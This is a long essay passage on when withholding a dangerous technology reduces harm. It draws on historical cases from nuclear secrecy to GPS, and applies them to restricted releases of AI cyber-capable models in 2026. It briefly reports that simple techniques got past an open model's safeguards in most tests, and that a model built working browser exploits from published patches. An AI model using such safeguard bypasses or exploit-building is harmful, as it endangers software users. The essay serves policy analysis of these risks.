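People who withhold a dangerous technology have long had to worry that someone they don't control will develop it anyway. The physicist Leo Szilard faced this problem in February 1939, weeks after German chemists reported that uranium atoms could split. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, a chain reaction could follow, and perhaps a bomb. Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, asked physicists in several countries to stop publishing such research so that Nazi Germany could not learn from it. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris still published its neutron measurements that spring, and the Americans then published theirs.

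### Nuclear secrets

Szilard had more success in 1940. Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University had found that graphite absorbs very few neutrons, so it could be used in a reactor to slow neutrons and keep the chain reaction going. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish the measurement. Mark and Scher quote a history of American secrecy by Arvin Quist, which credits this decision with a large effect. German physicists got a similar measurement wrong and turned to heavy water instead, but they never obtained enough of it for their key experiments. Quist thinks the German program might have gone very differently if its scientists had seen the American figure.

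Some historians think the secret mattered less. They argue that German army scientists learned that purer graphite might work but considered it too expensive. Germany also spent far less on a bomb than the United States did.

No law required Fermi's silence. Later in 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit organized a committee of scientists to review sensitive papers, which American journals agreed to send it. Authors cooperated because they too feared a German bomb, and many of the papers came out after the war. But in 1942 the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing. He concluded from their absence that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to tell Stalin.

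Congress made secrecy a legal duty in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act defines "restricted data" to include the design of nuclear weapons and the production of the material inside them. Such information is secret from the moment it exists until the government declassifies it, even if a private citizen works it out independently. Lawyers call this "born secret". The act also ended wartime sharing with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb.

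The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, with help from spies inside the American project, and Britain tested its own in 1952. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began an experiment to see whether a country could design a bomb without spies. It hired young physicists who had no access to nuclear secrets and asked them to design one from published sources. They had a credible design about three years later.

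Mark and Scher see the act as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research. They note that only nine countries have nuclear weapons and that nobody has publicly reported a terrorist group with one. But they concede that secrecy may have contributed to this only indirectly, since the basic science was public before the war and a bomb also required huge factories. The Livermore experiment supports this. A design is of little use without enriched uranium or plutonium, and governments and inspectors could watch for the plants that make them.

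In 1979 the government tested the "born secret" rule by trying to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The author, Howard Morland, had never held a security clearance and had pieced the design together from public documents, factory tours and interviews. The government argued that the design was still restricted data, and a judge blocked publication in March. During the case, a researcher found that the Los Alamos laboratory had mistakenly left a report with weapons secrets on its public library shelves. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, with much the same information as the article. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November. No higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional.

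### Secrecy orders on patents

Inventors normally publish an invention in exchange for a patent. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defense agencies can inspect patent applications before publication. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and withhold the patent. An inventor who violates the order risks up to two years in prison.

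An order lasts at most one year, but the agency can renew it any number of times by stating that the national interest still requires secrecy. During a war or declared national emergency, the order stays in force without renewal until some months after the war or emergency ends. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. He can also claim compensation from the agency for his losses and for any government use of the invention, and can sue if the agency offers too little. Losses are hard to prove because a court has to value a product that nobody was allowed to sell.

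Patent Office figures collected by the Federation of American Scientists show 6,057 secrecy orders in force at the end of the 2022 fiscal year, up from 5,135 in 2010. The annual review evidently ends few of them. The agency that wanted the secrecy conducts the review, and it loses little by renewing. Even so, an inventor under one of these orders has a deadline, a right of appeal and a claim to compensation. Anthropic and its customers had none of these under the export-control letter of June 2026.

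### Cryptography from 1977 to 2000

The NSA makes codes for the US government and breaks those of other countries. It had little competition from universities until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met communicate in secret. In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineers' society IEEE, warning that its conferences on cryptography might violate arms-export rules. The NSA said he had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyers were worried enough that Hellman presented two of his students' papers at a conference that October, because the university could defend a professor more easily than a student.

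The government also used secrecy orders. In 1978 it imposed one on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and another on a cheap voice scrambler invented by Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle. Davida and Nicolai went to the press, and the government withdrew both orders within months.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a compromise. In 1981, a study group of mathematicians, university representatives and an NSA lawyer recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the agency before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, a committee with outside members could consider disputes, and the author could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. The NSA asked for changes to only a handful of papers, many researchers never sent theirs, and the arrangement gradually fell out of use.

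Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, had discovered public-key cryptography by 1974 but told nobody outside the intelligence world until 1997. Diffie and Hellman found it independently within a couple of years, so the main effect of the secrecy was to deny GCHQ's mathematicians credit for the discovery.

Export controls lasted longer. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition, so in the mid-1990s Netscape sold Americans a browser with 128-bit keys and foreigners one with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the foreign version in eight days using spare computers. Foreign firms could sell stronger products, and American companies complained of losing customers. Bernstein's lawsuit added to the pressure on the rules. In January 2000 the Commerce Department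 allowed companies to export mass-market encryption of any strength to most of the world after a single review.

The export rule was meant to keep foreigners' messages readable, but it still left Americans exposed fifteen years after it ended. In 2015 researchers found that an attacker could trick many browsers and websites into falling back on the old export-grade encryption, which engineers had never removed. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's website.

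### The NSA and AI cryptography in 2026

In 2026 the NSA again tried to influence private research on codes, though this time AI models were doing much of the mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that effectively halves the strength of the keys in HAWK, a candidate for a new federal standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Human experts had reviewed HAWK for two years before Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, sent advance copies to the US government, and published the full method with working code in July.

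Anthropic could be this open because nobody was using HAWK yet. The company added that researchers should consider what to do if a model found a flaw that immediately affected real systems.

By then the labs and the government were discussing such a possibility in private, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

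The NSA reportedly asked the companies to pause their cryptography research. It wanted any further work confined to a small team working closely with the agency, according to a New York Times report cited by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had put such work on hold in October and that Google had almost stopped its own in November (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*). OpenAI had reportedly paused too, but VandeHei considers it unclear whether all the labs complied.

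On 2 December, the federal bodies that lead on cyber policy (ONCD), code-breaking (NSA) and the defense of civilian networks (CISA) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gave their own account three days later, which did not mention a pause. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had reported them to the government. The weaknesses did not affect the new post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models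 from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

The NSA responded publicly on 8 December, saying it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was helping the companies defend themselves against foreign spies (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). It did not say whether it had asked them to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026). The agency may have been disputing only how reporters described its request.

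The NSA is also considering formal rules, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. It might require government security clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography and demand to see significant findings first. It might also limit how far commercial users can use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Clearances normally go only to American citizens, so requiring them would exclude many of the labs' own researchers. The limits on commercial users would affect the public, including academics who test ciphers professionally.

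Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, objects to slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports delaying the disclosure of a dangerous flaw while people repair the affected systems. But she argues that people can trust a cipher only after many experts have failed to break it, and that nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a few labs. Goldwasser has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but GCHQ's experience supports her point about confining mathematics. According to Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, leading companies and independent experts also think that controls on research would harm national security.

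The government had a better reason for secrecy in 2026 than in 1977, when the NSA feared that public research would produce codes it could not read. This time, attackers might break codes that everyone already relied on, and defenders needed time to replace them. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to new codes in the first half of 2027. Keeping the method of attack secret until others have also switched follows the usual practice for software flaws.

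Pausing the research is harder to defend. A pause helps if China's best route to the discovery is to steal it from an American lab, as some officials feared. But if Chinese researchers can make the discovery themselves, a pause only delays the Americans who would have warned everyone else. The government has published no evidence about which is more likely.

Secrecy about what the labs had found also had a drawback. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government had identified the affected standards. Without that information, people online spread rumors that RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods, had collapsed, or that banks had only days left. A bank with a thousand systems to upgrade could not tell from the announcements which to upgrade first.

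The 1981 review scheme was weak, but its terms were public, and an author who disagreed with the NSA could still publish. In 2026 the government announced no terms, legal authority or end date for the reported pause. No American law makes privately produced cryptography "born secret", as the Atomic Energy Act does for weapons designs. Like OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 in June, the pause apparently depended on companies agreeing to a request. VandeHei says that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, though he considers the cooperation over encryption a good example of planning ahead.

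### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Both teams wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic, and which mutations health officials should look for. The same information could have helped someone make a more contagious virus.

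The US government had funded the research and asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the main conclusions without the methods and mutations. Its advice wasn't binding, but *Science* and *Nature*, which had the papers, agreed to delay publication while officials looked for a way to give the details to researchers who needed them. In January 2012 the virologists also paused their experiments for 60 days, a pause that eventually lasted about a year.

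Officials tried and failed to set up something like a trusted access program for two scientific papers. They would have had to decide which scientists, in which countries, had a legitimate need, and keep the details from spreading among hundreds of people. American law offered few options between classifying research and letting anyone read it. In February, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favored publishing both papers in full after a delay.

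The board reconsidered in March. Kawaoka and Fouchier had revised their papers, and Fouchier had made clear that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The Dutch government still made Fouchier apply for an export license before he could send his revised paper to *Science*, and granted one in April. The papers came out in May and June.

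The delay of about six months did not keep the mutations secret, but it gave experts outside the two laboratories time to question the work, and their questions led to clearer papers. The US government also adopted a policy of looking for such dangers earlier, when it funds an experiment. That made sense because editors who receive a finished paper can do little about results that dozens of colleagues may already have heard at a conference.

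### A deliberately inaccurate GPS

The US Defense Department built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its own forces but also let civilians use it. From 1990 it added errors to the civilian signal to stop enemies from guiding weapons with GPS. An ordinary receiver could be wrong by up to about 100 meters, while American forces and their allies used an encrypted signal without these errors. The department needed no license or court order to degrade the civilian signal, because it owned the satellites.

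During the Gulf War, the army did not have enough military receivers and bought civilian ones, so the department switched the errors off until the war ended. Civilians also found a way around the errors. A receiver at a known location can measure the error and broadcast a correction to others nearby. By the late 1990s, the US Coast Guard was broadcasting corrections to ships to remove the errors the department had added.

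In 1996 President Bill Clinton promised that the United States would stop deliberately degrading civilian GPS signals within ten years, with a yearly review from 2000. He ended the practice in May 2000, after the military had shown that it could deny GPS to an enemy in one region without degrading it elsewhere. Civilian receivers became about ten times more accurate overnight, and car navigation spread quickly.

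Like the GPS errors, the safeguards on Fable 5 gave the public a useful but weaker version of something that selected users had in full. But civilians knew roughly how inaccurate GPS was and could plan for it, whereas a Fable 5 user cannot tell in advance which question will trigger a safeguard. Clinton's decision suggests that a weaker public version stops making sense once the owner can block dangerous users directly or everyone else has a way around the restriction.

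### Where AI differs

The government owned the bomb and the GPS satellites and paid for the bird flu research, but it does not own Claude or Astra. To withhold them, it must either persuade the companies that make them or use legal powers that Congress wrote for other purposes. Unlike Fermi, the companies also have subscribers, investors and commercial rivals, so they may want to release a model early or keep it for their best customers.

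AI models have far more uses than most of the technologies withheld earlier. A secrecy order on a voice scrambler affects people who want one, while the June shutdown of Fable 5 affected lawyers and biologists as well as would-be attackers.

Rivals can also catch up much faster in AI. Europe's alternative to GPS began offering services in 2016, more than twenty years after GPS was fully working. OpenAI had a model comparable to Mythos Preview in five months. A country that obtains a bomb design still has to make the uranium or plutonium, but a thief who copies a model's weights needs only enough computers to run the model.

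AI is easier to control in one respect, because a company can withdraw a hosted model after release. Nobody can recall a published paper, so the biosecurity board had to decide before publication. Being able to withdraw a model weakens the case for keeping it back until every doubt is settled, but the company cannot withdraw information that people have already obtained from it. A cryptographic weakness found by a model is as permanent a discovery as the graphite measurement, and once someone has published it, withdrawing the model would not make it secret again.

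| Case | What was withheld, by whom and from whom | Power used | Review | How long, and why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission research | Physicists kept measurements from Germany | None; voluntary | A committee of scientists from 1940 | Until wartime secrecy, then law, took over |
| Restricted data | US government keeps weapons designs from everyone without clearance | Atomic Energy Act | The government decides what to declassify | Since 1946; still in force |
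| *The Progressive* | US government kept an article from readers | Atomic Energy Act and a court order | A federal judge | Six months; a newspaper printed similar information |
| Patent secrecy | US agencies keep inventions from the public | Invention Secrecy Act | Yearly renewal by the agency; appeal to the Commerce Secretary | Often many years; ends when the agency stops renewing |
| Cryptography papers | NSA sought to keep research from foreign governments | Warnings and secrecy orders, then voluntary review | From 1981, a committee for disputes | Late 1970s and 1980s; researchers stopped taking part |
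| Encryption exports | US government kept strong products from foreigners | Export controls | License applications; lawsuits | Loosened in 2000 after foreign competition and lawsuits |
| AI cryptography | Anthropic and OpenAI keep methods from the public; NSA reportedly sought a research pause | Company choice; a reported government request | None announced | Since autumn 2026; no end date |
| Bird flu papers | Journals and authors kept methods from readers | Advice from a federal board; a Dutch export license | The board, twice, and a WHO meeting | About six months; the board changed its mind |
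| Civilian GPS | Defense Department kept full accuracy from civilians | Ownership of the satellites | Presidential review | 1990 to 2000; corrections were common and regional denial was possible |

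## Does withholding a model reduce harm?

Withholding a model can keep a dangerous capability from attackers who have no other way to get it, or it can delay them while defenders prepare. Anthropic claimed only the second benefit for Claude Mythos Preview, because it expected rivals to catch up within a year.

How much harm a company prevents by withholding a model depends on the marginal risk of releasing it. Suppose a new model helps an amateur complete 40 of 50 hacking tasks. The release adds little risk if she could already complete 38 with a model on sale elsewhere, but a lot if she could complete only 5. Testing only the new model would not distinguish these cases.

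The answer also changes with time. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, argued that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, and that governments should not restrict models on such weak evidence. About seven months later, Mythos Preview was building working attacks on its own, so that assessment no longer held for hacking. But the marginal risk of releasing Mythos Preview then began to fall as rivals caught up. Withholding a model can give defenders a head start with a capability, but it protects hardly anyone once attackers obtain an equivalent.

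### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a model can find 10,000 serious flaws in the world's software. Its developer gives it only to selected defenders, whose software contains 6,000 of those flaws, and they repair 600 a month. Attackers get an equally capable model after six months, when the defenders have repaired 3,600 flaws. If the developer had released the model to everyone without safeguards, attackers would have had it on the first day, with all 10,000 flaws still open.

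The table varies these invented numbers.

| Invented case | Flaws in the software of defenders with access | Repaired each month | Head start | Repaired before attackers catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release without safeguards | 10,000 | 10% | None | 0 |
| Restricted release | 6,000 | 10% | 6 months | 3,600 |
| Restricted release, slow repairs | 6,000 | 2% | 6 months | 720 |
| Restricted release, early leak | 6,000 | 10% | 1 month | 600 |
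| General release with safeguards | 10,000 | 10% | 4 months | 4,000 |

In the last case, every defender can use the model, and its safeguards stop attackers from misusing it for four months. Defenders repair 1,000 flaws a month instead of 600, so they repair more in total than under the restricted release, even though they have less time. The restricted release would be better only if the safeguards failed in less than 3.6 months.

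If everyone makes repairs at the same speed, that speed does not affect the break-even point, but it does determine how much the head start is worth. Exclusion is purely harmful when attackers already have an equally capable model, because it slows repairs without slowing any attack.

The calculation counts all flaws equally, although a flaw in a power grid matters more than one in a photo app. Anthropic admitted the defenders whose failure would harm the most people, so the head start it gave them probably did more good than the calculation shows.

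### How many flaws did defenders repair?

On 22 May 2026, Anthropic reported that it and its Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, but it did not say how many the partners had repaired. It gave some encouraging examples, such as a Palo Alto Networks release with over five times the usual number of patches. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that a later survey of some partners counted at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities discovered between April and July, but that figure also doesn't show how many were repaired.

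Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects produced better repair figures. By the same date in May, the company had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had repaired 75, or 14%. Anthropic pointed out that maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that its count had probably missed some repairs. It also admitted that it was adding work to an overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

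The repair rate did not improve. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that on 2 November Anthropic's public ledger showed 37,966 findings from the scan and only 217 repairs, 15 of them since early September. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, calls this a staggering failure.

Comparing 217 with 37,966 is unfair, however, because most of the findings were candidates that no human had checked. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) lists another 4,866 reports that maintainers had received and the ledger did not mark as fixed. By the ledger's count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The ledger also seems to miss repairs, since VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger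 marks as fixed. Even if the true rate is twice as high, attackers who now get a similar model will find most of these flaws still open.

The quality of the reports is part of the problem. By May, reviewers had confirmed about 91% of the 1,752 serious findings they checked. But Anthropic also sent unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, 1,129 by late May and nearly 5,000 by October. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, assessed 25 of the 34 reports that VulnCheck counts. He rejected 19 and rated the other six as low severity. This is a small sample from one heavily studied program, but it shows how a model can find flaws faster and still leave the maintainer with more work.

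Companies repaired their own code much faster because they could change it without waiting for a volunteer. In three weeks, business customers patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. The head start therefore helped a company like Cloudflare more than a small open-source project, and some defenders outside Glasswing could make good progress without Mythos.

### How long did the head start last?

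In April, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a simulated network attack with 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview within weeks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the institute's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%. Mythos Preview had earlier scored 73% with the institute, so a three-point gap means little. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 also became the second model to complete the whole network attack. OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 to the public, although with safeguards that an attacker would have had to bypass.

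These results weaken but do not refute the case for withholding Mythos Preview. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so two models that did equally well there could still perform differently against a well-protected target. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview also moved ahead again, completing the same network attack in six of ten attempts and a second one, which no model had finished before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

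AISLE, a security company that sells its own AI tools, tested whether small, inexpensive models could find flaws that Anthropic had publicized in April. It showed them only the relevant pieces of code. All eight models it tried spotted a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a leading example. But AISLE had already done the hardest part by choosing which code to show them. An attacker starts with millions of lines and does not know where the flaw is, or whether there is one. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes a smaller, cheaper model as just as good if the user supplies more scaffolding, meaning the instructions and software that guide a model through a job. Because such models need more guidance, they help a skilled attacker more than an amateur.

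Open-weight models are a more lasting problem because attackers can remove their safeguards and nobody can switch them off. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best ones four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was about four months on short tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), supports the lower figure. It found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 from February.

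In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a gap of six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. The research group Epoch AI, which published that estimate, had found that the gap in general ability had averaged only four months since January (*Open-weight models*). The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on.

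A six-month gap also represents a larger difference in capability than it used to. The institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and three months later it shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. An attacker six months behind may therefore face defenders with a much stronger model.

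Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, less than five months after Glasswing began. On 29 September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived" and that, in tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in calling GLM-5.3 dangerous, but the security firm Irregular found it was the strongest open model the firm had tested. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once but trailed the leading closed models (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Defenders' head start over attackers using open-weight models thus lasted about five months, or somewhat longer for the hardest attacks.

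For some flaws it can end much sooner, because attackers can learn from a published repair what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the repairs that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet sent to users. The model produced a working attack on each of six recent versions, at about $1,000 per version and within 48 hours, though the researchers first spent more than $100,000 on preparation and experiments. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a separate unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since repaired, and similar attempts on Chrome failed. Still, a defender gains little from a repair until users install it, so the 3,600 repairs in the invented example should include only installed ones.

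### What exclusion costs defenders

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform found that safeguards on American frontier models got in the way of investigating the attack. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Anthropic's verification program reduces this drawback only for some users. The Hacker News reports that in a test of 50 cyber tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 for an ordinary customer and 46 for a member of the lowest tier, Defense Access. It blocked none for members of the next tier and completed 34 for them, as many as it did without safeguards. So the safeguards stop someone who openly asks for help with an attack, and vetting can lift them. But a defender who needs to test an attack on her own system must qualify for the higher tier.

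Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, thinks this is overstated because a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a criminal gang can. They can both be right, since a company with a skilled security team benefits from an open model immediately, while a hospital with two IT staff may never use it and still face attackers who do.

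### Why software differs from pathogens

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that publishing dangerous research improves security when it helps defenders more than attackers. How much it helps each side depends on whether that side would have learned the information anyway and whether it can use it. The benefit to defenders also depends on whether publication prompts people to look for a remedy, whether a good remedy exists, and how hard the remedy is to spread.

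Attackers may discover a browser flaw on their own, but the browser's maker can usually repair it, and an update can reach hundreds of millions of users within days. Security researchers therefore normally tell a software maker about a flaw before publishing it. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume that this practice would suit their field, because many harms from AI can't be fixed with a patch.

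Delaying a model's release is less useful against pathogens. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and developers designed vaccines within weeks, but the first large vaccination campaigns in Western countries began only in December. Health workers then had to vaccinate billions of people one at a time. If a model taught someone to make a more contagious virus, defenders would not get a list of flaws to repair before the attack. A delay would help only if governments used it to prepare, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling protective equipment.

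Some software is also hard to repair because it runs on old equipment, such as that in water plants and power stations, that operators cannot easily switch off for an update. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* describes an open letter in which more than 100 companies warned that such organizations had only months to prepare, but made no specific commitments to help them. A five-month head start does little for a plant that replaces its control system every 20 years, so safeguards against attacks on such equipment may have to stay in place longer than safeguards against attacks on browsers.

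### Does AI help novices in the laboratory?

In biology, the argument for withholding rests more on marginal risk than on a head start, and the best experiment on that risk found little effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted tasks in a real laboratory that resembled the steps for producing a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

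The result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but not conclusive. So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The participants were also novices, so the trial did not measure how much a model would help a trained biologist. The main limitation is that the models are now more than a year old, so the result may not apply to current ones.

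Developers have reached more worrying conclusions about newer models. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower risk threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which covers known weapons. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgment but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

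These conclusions are consistent with the trial. Hong and colleagues measured what people managed to do in a laboratory, while Anthropic has to decide on safeguards before anyone can run such a trial on its newest model, and a mistake could kill many people. That is a good reason to be cautious about requests that could help make a weapon, but the trial does not support withholding a whole model from biologists.

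### Leaks and misuse of accounts

A restricted release gives no extra time to prepare if the model leaks. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download, and Meta could not take them back.

With hosted access, the more likely danger is that someone uses an account they shouldn't have. Anthropic's complaint about 24,000 fraudulent accounts shows how hard it is to keep determined users out of a public service, and the theft of METR's API key shows that even a trusted organization can lose control of its access. A company can close a stolen account once it notices the theft, but the thief will still know about any flaws they have already found.

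Every new member therefore means that more software gets repaired, but also adds another possible leak. In the invented example, doubling the number of members could be a mistake if it cut the head start from six months to one. Letting customers receive repairs without instructing the model, as Anthropic does with Claude Security, reduces this conflict because it makes a stolen login much less useful.

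### Attacks that did not happen

Attackers were known to have used only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic, and VulnCheck takes this as evidence that the company exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if defenders repaired the flaws before attackers could use them, if criminals had easier ways in, as they often do, or if some attacks went unnoticed.

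Comparing Glasswing's members with organizations left out would not settle whether the program reduced harm. Anthropic chose members whose failure would do the most damage. That also makes them attractive targets, so they might suffer more attacks than outsiders even if the program worked. Many victims also keep break-ins private, and investigators often cannot tell which model, if any, an attacker used.

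Repairs are easier to measure than prevented attacks. Anthropic could ask its partners how many of the serious flaws they found with Mythos Preview they had repaired by the time Z.ai released GLM-5.3, and how many of their users had installed the updates by then. The answers would show how much of the head start defenders had used, though not how many attacks the delay prevented.

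## What are the moral arguments for and against a right of access?

Even if withholding a model prevents harm, the people who go without it may have a moral complaint. Those who want wider access appeal to liberty, fairness, the danger of concentrated power and the need for accountability. Those who defend withholding point to the damage one user can do, the risk that the least cautious developer decides for everyone, and a developer's freedom to refuse access.

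### Liberty and the burden of proof

The liberty argument starts from John Stuart Mill's principle in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict what a person does only to prevent harm to others. Nearly everyone who uses an AI model harms nobody. So anyone who wants to stop people from using one must first show that their use would cause harm and that no milder measure would prevent it.

The commentary in AI Frontiers applies this reasoning to open-weight models. It argues that people would not accept restrictions on speech, groceries or electricity without specific evidence of harm, and that a frightening estimate deserves less weight when nobody is confident in it. The commentary accepts controls on products with no plausible lawful use, and would let governments require outside testing before release.

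The best reply is that conclusive evidence of danger may come only when the disaster happens. The evidence required should depend on whether anyone can undo a mistake, so a company can reasonably release a hosted model on weaker evidence of safety than it would need before publishing the weights.

Mill discussed poison, a dual-use product. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would make poison expensive or impossible to get for legitimate uses. He preferred that sellers record each buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose, so that a murderer would know the police could trace the sale. AI companies' identity checks rest on a similar idea.

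The liberty argument counts against the June order, because the government stopped a willing company from serving willing customers and published no evidence that this was necessary. It does not count against Anthropic's decision in April to keep Mythos Preview from the public, because a company that declines to sell a product does not interfere with anyone's liberty, and Mill's principle does not entitle anyone to the product.

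### Fairness between competitors

According to the fairness argument, a company or government that chooses who can use a model owes a justification to the people it leaves out. People compete for jobs, contracts and discoveries, so if the model helps some of them win, others lose, even though nobody has taken anything from them.

Economists call something a positional good when its value to one person depends on how much of it others have. A firm whose model was good enough last month may lose its next contract if a rival gets a better model. Leicht therefore thinks that competing firms need the best AI.

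But competitors have always had unequal tools. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, gives the example of a job applicant who loses to a rival who knew more. The applicant is worse off, but nobody has wronged him. To show that they were wronged, losers have to show that the rival got the advantage unfairly.

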